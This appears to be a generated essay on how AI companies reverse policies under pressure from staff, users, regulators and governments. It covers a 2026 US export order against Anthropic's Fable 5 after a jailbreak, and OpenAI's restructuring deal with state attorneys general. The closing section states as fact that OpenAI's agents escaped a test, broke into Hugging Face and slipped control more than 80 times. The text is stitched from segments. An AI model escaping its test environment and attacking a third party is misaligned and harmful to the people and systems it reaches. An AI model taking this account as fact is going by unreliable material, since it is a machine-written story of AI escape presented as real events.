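| Project Maven, 2018 | 87 days | Renewal of the contract | The existing contract until it expired, and other military work |

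### Why some reversals are so fast

Much of the difference comes from how much each company had to give up. OpenAI still had the old version of GPT-4o and only needed to restore it. Its terms for departing employees earned it no revenue, and once public, they could deter specialists it wanted to hire. Anthropic already sent flagged requests on other subjects to Opus 4.8, so it could extend that arrangement, though it lost some protection against people who probe the filter.

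Google had more to lose. Press reports at the time valued the Maven contract at only $9 million to $15 million, but leaked emails showed that managers expected the work to grow to as much as $250 million a year. Leaving also meant disappointing a very large customer.

A clear demand helps because the company knows what will satisfy its critics. Lambert asked about a visible classifier, which was nearly the solution Anthropic adopted the next day. Willison was just as clear about what he wanted, but Anthropic did not do it. Clarity seems to speed up concessions that are easy for the company to make, without making difficult ones easier.

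The critics' relationship to the company also matters. Many of those who objected to Fable 5 used Claude for their work, and those who complained about GPT-4o were its users. In the other two cases, the pressure came from current or former staff. These people could hurt the company directly by leaving or by discouraging others from joining. Anthropic also had investors to consider. Goldman reported that the company had confidentially filed for a share offering just over a week before the release, although nobody has shown that this influenced the decision.

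How a company first responds may also affect how quickly it reverses a decision. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for reversing itself without first defending the policy in public. Altman's first reply in 2024 dealt with the equity but left former staff bound by their promise not to criticise, and Piper's next article kept the story going until OpenAI released them. There are too few cases to separate this from the other causes, since all three fast reversals also required the company to give up little and met a clear demand from people it needed.

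### The refusals that nobody reports

These four cases are well documented because the companies changed course. Journalists can report a reversal as a second story, and it usually comes with an apology. Complaints that companies ignore often disappear without a public response. As with King's boycotts, the known cases therefore make pressure look more successful than it is.

Press reports can overstate how often companies give way if they cover reversals more than refusals. Suppose critics make 100 serious complaints and companies give way over 10 of them. If the press reports all 10 reversals but only 10 of the 90 refusals, a reader would conclude that companies give way half the time, when the true rate is one in ten. Known reversals are also probably faster than the typical one, because few people will connect a complaint with a quiet policy change a year later.

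Google's refusal to drop Project Nimbus, in a later dispute, did make the news. Under the $1.2 billion contract, signed in 2021, Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli government. Some Google employees campaigned against it for years, with demands much like those over Maven. On 16 April 2024 protesters occupied company offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and more the following week, and it kept the contract. It said the work did not involve highly sensitive or classified military tasks relevant to weapons or intelligence.

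The comparison with Maven is imperfect because far fewer employees protested openly in 2024, and Google had cut about 12,000 jobs the year before, which gave staff more reason to fear for their own. The contract was also far larger, even though Google shared it with Amazon and the work ran over several years. With more revenue at stake and less pressure from staff, a company has less reason to concede. By firing the protesters, Google also showed the remaining staff that they might lose their jobs if they joined the next campaign.

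## A government stops a release and terms are negotiated in private

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not ignore the order as Google could ignore the staff who opposed Project Nimbus. It switched both models off for everyone, three days after releasing them. It then negotiated with officials in private, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a stricter filter and a set of promises to the government.

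### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security in private on 2 June, ten days before his administration acted against Anthropic. The order took a gentler approach to powerful models than that action did, and it was milder than the draft he had been due to sign on 21 May. He rejected that draft hours before the planned signing, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Industry representatives had also objected that a longer review period would slow product releases, as EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* notes.

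*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", which are models whose hacking abilities exceed a level that officials set with classified tests. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

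Under section 3(c), this part of the order does not authorise the government to require a licence or advance clearance for releasing an AI model. But Trump left intact whatever powers agencies already had under other laws, and the Commerce Department soon used one of them.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and was meant only for partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people, so Fable 5 depends on its safeguards to be suitable for the public. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), testers including the US and British governments had spent thousands of hours in total trying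 to defeat those safeguards before the launch.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of the researchers' report.

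At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and News Times ran its report as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement would last until further notice, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

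Reporters who saw Lutnick's letter described his reasons differently. Freifeld reported for Reuters that Lutnick had warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, while Bloomberg wrote that he had given no basis for the restrictions. Both accounts can be right, because he named a type of risk that the law recognises but did not explain how these models created it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* similarly criticises him for not identifying which military intelligence uses the models would make possible. Anthropic said on the day that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

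### How a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular item. The letter takes effect immediately. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that it avoids the public notice and comment that precede an ordinary rule. The government had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

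US export law also covers some transfers within the country. If a company in California gives controlled technology to a French engineer in the same office, the law can treat this as an export to France, called a deemed export. US permanent residents don't count as foreign for this purpose, but people on temporary visas do.

The department then treated using a model over the internet as receiving the model. Use by a customer in Toronto, a French student in Chicago or many of Anthropic's own researchers therefore required a licence. A restriction on one group of customers works as a general ban if the seller cannot tell who belongs to the group, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It could either risk penalties every time a foreigner used the models or switch them off, and it switched them off that evening.

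Lawyers doubted that the department had this power. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which companies had relied on to treat remote access to cloud software as not subject to export controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

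The Harvard Law Review essay adds that someone who uses Fable 5 never sees its weights or code. Anthropic has warned that a rival could collect enough of the model's answers to train a copy, but the essay doubts that this should matter under the export rules. Those rules do not treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the original code.

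An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to cancel the order. Anthropic, which was already suing the government over a Pentagon decision, complied with the order and negotiated. Legal doubts about the order gave the company something to bargain with, as Mnookin and Kornhauser would expect, but a court victory months later would have been worth much less than a quick return to the market.

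### Eighteen days of talks

Anthropic's staff met officials online over the first weekend, and its technical staff went to the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. By then the public knew about the order mainly from Anthropic's statement and from leaks. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican House members sent Lutnick twelve questions, published in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what tests the department had relied on, whether unrestricted models could do the same things, whether officials had first given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, and who could decide to restore access.

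Lutnick made the first concession on 26 June, in a second letter that allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners. He credited the company with "significant progress". According to Mayer Brown, the exemption also covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but Lutnick granted none for Fable 5. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that over 100 companies and federal agencies were approved. About 200 firms had been using Mythos through Glasswing earlier in the month.

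The model with fewer safeguards thus came back first, which suggests that officials considered who would use a model as well as how strong its safeguards were. They could check a hundred organisations individually, but not the public.

The known details of the talks come from anonymous sources. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) cites them as saying that Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown had met Lutnick and other senior officials, and that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, took a hands-off role, which reduced friction. Officials reportedly promised to lift the restrictions once Anthropic had dealt with their security concerns, but nobody told the reporters exactly what that would require.

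On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The government still had a say in who got access to Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to extend access to its other Glasswing partners, in the United States and abroad, but it wrote that it was still coordinating with officials on doing so.

### What each party gave

The terms are known from Anthropic's own account, published on 30 June, and from Lutnick's letter of the same day, which reporters for The New York Times and Reuters saw. Frenkel and Swanson described the letter for the Times, and *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) summarised the Reuters account.

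| Term | Given by | What it involves | How the public knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the licence requirement | Commerce Department | Anthropic can offer both models to foreign nationals again | Anthropic's post; letter seen by reporters |
| New classifier | Anthropic | It blocks the reported jailbreak in over 99 per cent of cases but stops more harmless requests | Anthropic's post |
| Early access | Anthropic | Officials can test major new models and their safeguards before a broad release | Anthropic's post |
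| Reporting duties | Anthropic | The company tells the government about malicious activity and serious jailbreaks | Letter seen by reporters; Anthropic's post |
| Work on common standards | Anthropic | The company helps to write protocols for these and future models | Letter seen by reporters; Anthropic's post |
| Staff and computing power | Anthropic | The company supports government testing and joint research | Anthropic's post |
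| Right to reconsider | Kept by the Commerce Department | It can revisit its decision if Anthropic breaks its promises or circumstances change | Letter seen by reporters |

Anthropic wrote in its post that the controls were gone, but did not mention that the department "reserves the right to reevaluate the decisions made in this letter", as Frenkel and Swanson quote Lutnick. The phrase "circumstances change" is so broad that Anthropic could keep every promise and still face a new order.

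It is also unclear whether Anthropic gave the department a signed undertaking. Lutnick listed what the company had agreed to only in general terms, so outsiders cannot tell, for example, how quickly it must report malicious activity or who decides whether it has failed to do so.

Anthropic probably had to change little to keep some of its promises. It had worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years, and it presented its list as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. The department gave up an order that a court might have cancelled anyway.

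The classifier had a more visible downside for users. Anthropic admitted that it would interrupt ordinary coding and debugging more often but gave no figure. Even a small error rate can affect many harmless requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people send Fable 5 a million coding requests in a day and 100 of them use the jailbreak. A classifier that catches 99 per cent of the jailbreak attempts stops 99. If it also stops one in 200 harmless requests, it diverts about 5,000 of them, or roughly 50 for every real attempt.

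Before the dispute, Anthropic had deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that got slightly past the boundary would still yield nothing dangerous. The company says that Amazon's researchers got no further than this safety margin. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that, days after the model's return, some users complained that it refused basic biology questions and restricted coding tasks more than before. Anthropic promised to make the filter more precise.

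Requests that the new filter blocks still go to Opus 4.8, but Anthropic's main defence was that Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities. If that is true, the filter adds little protection unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop the request. The filter may still have been valuable to both sides, because the government could point to a repair and Anthropic could offer one without withdrawing the product.

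### A proposed scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic argued that the dispute had escalated because nobody had an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, it began drafting a scale. The first version scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, already offer.
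- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack the same technique makes possible.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how much skill and effort someone needs to turn the technique into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone can learn the technique.

A jailbreak that works on the first attempt, helps with many kinds of attack and is circulating online would score high on the last three criteria, but it would score low on the first if any free model could give the same help. The June proposal has no formula for combining the scores. For the most severe cases, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic said it would start adding protections as soon as it had confirmed the severity.

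A shared scale would help a company and a ministry discuss the same finding without arguing over the word "serious". This scale also favours Anthropic's side of the June dispute, because its first criterion compares the jailbroken model with others, as Anthropic had done in its own defence. An official worried about what a foreign intelligence service can do may not be reassured that it could have used a different model. Because the baseline rises as developers release more capable models, the same jailbreak scores lower each year, although an attacker could still do as much damage with it.

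The scale does not specify who assigns the scores. If Anthropic itself had rated Amazon's finding, officials who distrusted Anthropic's account in June would have had little reason to accept the score.

### Security risk or political leverage

Sacks gave the fullest public version of the government's case. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a serious jailbreak, and that the administration asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said Anthropic refused, and that the administration then reluctantly turned to the export control as a last resort. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an unnamed official who similarly told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

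There is a reasonable argument for acting before the facts were clear. Fable 5 had been public for three days, and only its safeguards kept users from the abilities of Mythos 5. An official who hears that researchers have found one way past those safeguards cannot know how many others exist. A two-week pause costs money, but a foreign intelligence service that learns to use the full model may keep what it finds.

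Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed nothing special. In its tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Eight models, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in disputing the claim, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the tests. The company warned that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, nobody could release a model.

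Anthropic did not object to government control in principle. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* records that, two days before the order, Amodei called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party. He also wanted the government to be able to block dangerous releases, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The dispute was therefore mainly about evidence and procedure.

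Some critics suspected politics had played a part. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export control as proof he had been right. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government did not plan similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. The think tank R Street also saw politics in the decision and cited a security researcher who thought Amazon's team had asked only what any defender would ask. In a remark quoted by thezvi, Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who had attacked Fable 5's hidden restriction on AI development, said he could not tell whether the government was targeting Anthropic or was simply extreme about national security.

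A purely political explanation does not fit the outcome very well. The government lifted its order against Anthropic within three weeks, in exchange for terms that mostly concerned security, and within two weeks of issuing the order it had also restricted a release by OpenAI. But it only made a request to OpenAI, while its order to Anthropic carried criminal penalties. The difference could reflect hostility or Anthropic's earlier refusal, if there was one.

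Neither of Anthropic's two statements mentions a request to withdraw the model. There are several accounts of a refusal, including a Politico report, cited by Bove, that Amodei had resisted such requests. The accounts whose sources are known came from officials or unnamed people. If Anthropic did refuse, the order followed a negotiation that the company had helped to end; otherwise, the government issued the order without first asking Anthropic to withdraw the model, which might have been enough.

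### The testimony in July

Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but an "is informed" letter does not require their formal approval. The government can therefore impose a licence requirement with fewer checks than it needs to grant a licence.

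Kessler would neither confirm nor deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. Asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body elsewhere in the Commerce Department.

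His answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If they thought so on 12 June, they gave Lutnick little reason to act. They may have reached this view only during the talks, or Anthropic may have overstated it. The public does not know what CAISI told Lutnick before he signed the letter, or what Amazon told the White House.

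Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly made major policy through private letters to individual companies. Some Republicans also questioned the agency's approach. Kessler replied to one of them that more regulation did not necessarily mean more national security.

### OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, had asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

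A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability and that the government now handled models of that calibre this way. Sam Altman had discussed the model with Lutnick the day before. Lutnick reportedly wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June, the day Anthropic received its partial clearance. About 20 partners got access, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had told the government about the partners' participation. This wording makes the disclosure sound like a courtesy, but Altman had told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

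The company also said publicly that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems. It accepted the delay as the fastest route to a wide release, which came on 9 July, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported. The preview had lasted 13 days.

OpenAI's own safety framework would not have required the government's list. The company reported that the most powerful version, GPT-5.6 Sol, did not reach the framework's Critical threshold for cyber capabilities, though it said uncertainty about its tests was one reason for a phased release. Officials can therefore apply a different, unpublished standard to a developer that has followed its own published rules.

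OpenAI had kept the administration informed since before the order against Anthropic, according to Axios's source. It lost less than Anthropic because it did not have to withdraw a product that customers were already using. Anthropic's models had been in use for three days, and the shutdown also cut off organisations that used them for defence. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, argued that the order had hurt those defenders, angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and cited it as a reason for Europe to develop its own AI.

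### A procedure or a single bargain

Officials examined one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, both with strong hacking abilities. A small group of approved organisations got access to each model first. The public got access to Anthropic's model five days later and to OpenAI's 13 days later. Both companies said they wanted a regular process for future releases, but there was none in June because the agencies were still designing the voluntary framework that Trump had ordered.

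The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final, but did not release the document, the measures officials would use or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not published the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Developers may have seen more than the public has, but outsiders don't know what the government asks of each company, so they cannot check whether it treats companies alike.

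Participation is formally voluntary, but at the July hearing Kessler said that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. A developer that declines to show a model to the government therefore has to consider that it might receive a letter like Anthropic's, even though Trump had disclaimed any intention to create a licence in his order. Baron's point about boycotts, that a credible threat can work without being carried out, applies here too.

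No second letter of this kind to an AI developer appears to have become public by December 2026. That is weak evidence that none exists, because BIS sends these letters confidentially and the public learned of the first one from the company that received it. Another developer that received one might quietly delay its model and attribute the delay to extra testing.

BIS issued a general rule on remote access in November, but it covers the use of advanced chips in data centres by companies headquartered in China and certain other places. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the bureau invited public comments on the rule for 60 days and kept the power to impose licence requirements by informing individual companies about risky data-centre uses. The June letter remains the main precedent for access to AI models, and the government withdrew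 it before the dispute produced a general rule.

The evidence so far fits a single bargain with Anthropic better than an established procedure, though the bargain has made later requests harder to refuse. In November, two House members introduced a bill to make government review before release compulsory, which would hardly be necessary if the existing arrangement already did so. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the NSA would conduct the reviews. By then, CAISI, which Kessler had named as the source of the government's risk assessments, had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to the news aggregator Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*.

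## Regulators that trade their consent for changes by the company

Unlike the Commerce Department, which stopped Anthropic before negotiating, the attorneys general of Delaware and California could bargain with OpenAI before it acted, because the company needed them not to object to a change in its corporate form. In October 2025 they allowed the change in exchange for written commitments. Both states published the terms, so most of OpenAI's promises are public, but some of the supporting documents are still private.

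### Why two states could stand in the way

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm to raise money for computing power. The nonprofit controlled that arm, which capped investors' returns.

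A charity cannot freely hand its assets to investors. CalMatters' *California is investigating OpenAI’s conversion to a for-profit company* (2025) describes a letter of 6 December 2024 in which a California deputy attorney general wrote that OpenAI's assets were "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose" under its founding articles. He asked what the assets were worth and how OpenAI intended to transfer them.

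California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, including those incorporated elsewhere. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits. In OpenAI's case, those beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

Neither official issues licences for this kind of transaction. An attorney general who objects has to ask a judge to stop it, and may lose. But waiting for a judge would have been risky for OpenAI, because the Japanese investor SoftBank could reduce its planned investment from as much as $40 billion to $20 billion if the company had not restructured by the end of 2025. A lawsuit that ran into 2026 could have cost OpenAI billions even if the company had won, so a promise not to sue was valuable to it.

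### The first plan and the campaign against it

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. The new corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would own shares in the business but no longer control it, and would hire its own staff and pursue charitable work in health care, education and science.

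Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had started her review on 9 October, after the first press reports of the plan. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine it. Some of the early opposition came from competitors. Meta wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 12 December urging him to stop the conversion, and Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, was trying to block it in court.

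The campaign Not For Private Gain published an open letter to the two attorneys general in April 2025. Its organisers included Page Hedley, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, and lawyers from advocacy groups. Other former OpenAI employees signed the letter. The signatories asked the attorneys general to stop the restructuring and keep the nonprofit in control of the company. The campaigners could do little to threaten OpenAI themselves, so they appealed to the two officials who could take it to court, an example of what Baron calls public politics.

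On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Its chairman, Bret Taylor, said the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice credits "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta and does not mention the campaign. The open letter was about two weeks old by then and cannot have started the process, because Jennings had been reviewing the plan for almost seven months. The letter may have made a weak compromise harder for the officials to accept, but nobody has published what was said in the talks.

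The campaign wrote to the attorneys general again on 12 May, objecting that the revised plan would still remove the cap on investors' profits and that "control" could mean anything from running the company to appointing its directors. More than five months of negotiations followed, which Jennings later called long and intensive. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta described "extensive negotiations" and concessions he had secured.

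An official whose consent a company needs can use it to bargain over other complaints. Parents had sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had guided their teenage son to suicide. In September 2025 Bonta said he had discussed the suit and other harms to children with Sam Altman and was "encouraged" by the response, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). A month later, the terms of the restructuring included a promise to keep reducing risks "to teens and others", even though such risks have little to do with corporate form.

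### What OpenAI undertook

OpenAI signed a memorandum dated 27 October with the California Department of Justice (2025). In return for the company's commitments, the attorney general "shall not object to the Recapitalization". Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection on much the same terms, and OpenAI completed the recapitalization on 28 October.

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has the "sole power and authority" to appoint the new corporation's directors and can also remove them. The corporation needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell its main assets or create new voting shares that would weaken the foundation's position. These rights come with a special class of shares and last only as long as the foundation keeps those shares, which the foundation's own board can decide to give up. The foundation could sue if the corporation ignored its rights.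 If the foundation's directors failed to use them, an attorney general could argue in court that the directors had neglected their duty to the charity.

Under another undertaking, the corporation's directors must "consider only the Mission", and not shareholders' financial interests, when they make decisions on safety and security. Suppose they are deciding whether to delay a model that is good at hacking, and a delay would cost $500 million. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation would weigh the $500 million against the danger, but OpenAI's directors must ignore it. The rule is part of the corporation's founding certificate, so breaking it would also breach company law. A breach would be hard to prove, however, because directors who released a model for the money could still give a safety reason for doing so.

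The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and can even stop a release altogether, including when the model is below the risk thresholds that would normally allow it. OpenAI therefore cannot overrule the committee by showing that a model passed the tests in the company's safety framework. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the corporation, but he can attend its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

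A contract between the foundation and the corporation gives the committee "an effective approval right" over safety decisions. The foundation could enforce that contract. Bonta is entitled to a copy of it and to advance notice of any material change in the committee's authority. Neither attorney general can order the committee to stop a model, but either could sue if committee members approved a dangerous release for commercial reasons.

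OpenAI must also warn California at least 21 days before the foundation agrees to certain changes, such as a new controlling owner, a different mission, a move out of the state or an end to the foundation's right to appoint directors. The 21 days start only when the notice is complete. If OpenAI gives notice on 1 March but doesn't supply all the important facts until 10 March, the foundation cannot consent until 31 March. In the meantime, Bonta can hire experts at the foundation's expense. He cannot veto the change, but he has time to prepare a lawsuit before it happens.

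For routine supervision, senior people from the corporation must be available to meet California officials every quarter, and members of the foundation's board must be available twice a year. OpenAI promised to provide "timely information about its operations" for these meetings. The corporation must also report publicly on its mission at least once a year, which Delaware does not require of public benefit corporations.

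Disputes over the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no fines, so Bonta would probably ask a judge to order OpenAI to comply. His promise not to object depends on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information. If OpenAI hid something important, he could object after all, though a court would be reluctant to undo the corporate structure after investors had put billions of dollars into it.

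The memorandum ends only if both parties agree in writing, which may be its most important difference from the promises in earlier cases. OpenAI needs the consent of Bonta or his successor to end it, whereas Google could drop its weapons pledge on its own.

### Twenty concessions and a divided verdict

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring*, from November 2025, counts 20 concessions. It calls the outcome a substantial improvement on the first proposal, but "still inherently contrary to OpenAI’s charitable mission". The table, based on the same organisation's comparison, shows how both judgements can be right.

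| Question | Structure from 2019 | Proposal of December 2024 | Result of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| What does the nonprofit control? | Management of the business | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's vote | Safety decisions and the choice of directors |
| Does the nonprofit govern AGI once it exists? | Yes | No | No, apart from its powers over safety and directors |
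| Must OpenAI stop competing and help a safer project that is close to AGI? | Yes, under its charter | Not mentioned | Yes, under its charter |
| What is the nonprofit's financial stake? | About 2 per cent, plus all profits above the cap | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9 to 19 per cent | About $130 billion, or 26 per cent, plus a warrant for more shares |

The attorneys general recovered much of what the first proposal would have removed, but not everything the nonprofit had before the proposal. A company that expects to negotiate has a reason to start with an extreme proposal, because regulators can then win many concessions and still end up below the old standard. Nothing shows that OpenAI planned this, but anyone counting its concessions should still compare the outcome with what the nonprofit had originally, not just with the first proposal.

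The campaign's main worry was that the same directors sat on both boards, with Kolter as the only exception. A director who has approved a release for the corporation may find it hard to oppose it for the foundation. Shareholders can also remove the corporation's directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of them in any twelve months. The charter promise in the table is also weaker than it looks, because OpenAI did not write it into the corporation's founding certificate.

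The campaign also objected to the warrant, which gives the foundation additional shares if the corporation's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. It feared that this would reward the foundation for speed when caution might serve the public better. OpenAI had not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers. It also had not published the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the safety committee's powers, so outsiders cannot tell exactly what the committee may do.

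OpenAI presented the same deal as a gain for its nonprofit foundation. Its announcement stressed that the foundation remained in control and would have far more money for its work, starting with a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. OpenAI also expected the foundation to become the largest long-term beneficiary of the company's success. This is a fair description of the foundation's finances if the company keeps growing, but it does not address the complaint that the foundation gave up day-to-day control of the technology it was created to govern.

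The undertakings required a slight separation of the boards: within a year, a second director besides Kolter had to serve only on the foundation's board. OpenAI appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics of the company, accepts that this met the minimum but points out that nine of the foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards.

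Delaware asked only for two such directors, and Christiano is clearly the second. California's text refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director", which could also mean that someone already on both boards had to leave the corporation's board. Bonta has not publicly objected. The campaign had asked for a term requiring OpenAI to staff the safety committee properly. The memorandum contains no such term, although the *OpenAI Report Card* claims it does.

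### California's suit after the Hugging Face intrusion

California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation of OpenAI in September 2026, after the company's agents escaped from a test in July and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. At the end of September he served OpenAI with a subpoena covering the break-in and other security incidents. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* notes that Iowa's attorney general was leading a 15-state request for information and that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating several developers.

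Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November in the San Francisco court that the memorandum names for disputes, but he did not base the case on the memorandum. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* lists the same two claims. The department's earlier announcement of the subpoena, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), did not mention the memorandum either.

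Bonta had good reasons to use general laws rather than the memorandum. The memorandum mostly covers who makes decisions about safety, whereas he alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous and misled the public about its precautions. The general laws also offer stronger remedies. He is asking for changes to OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

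The fines could be trivial or very large, depending on what counts as a violation. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests. IBTimes UK stresses that these self-reported incidents are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the fines would total $400,000. If it counted every user who had relied on a misleading statement, they could total billions.

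Bonta could still bring this case because he had reserved all his rights in the memorandum. The memorandum may also help him indirectly. One of the two named defendants is the OpenAI Foundation, whose safety committee has authority to oversee how the company develops and releases models. The foundation insisted in 2025 that it was in control, so it would find it awkward to argue that it had no responsibility for the tests.

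OpenAI's promise of "timely information" seems to have been less useful to Bonta. It is much vaguer than a subpoena, and he alleges that OpenAI answered even his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Officials' quarterly meetings with the company are private, so it is unknown whether they raised the subject there.

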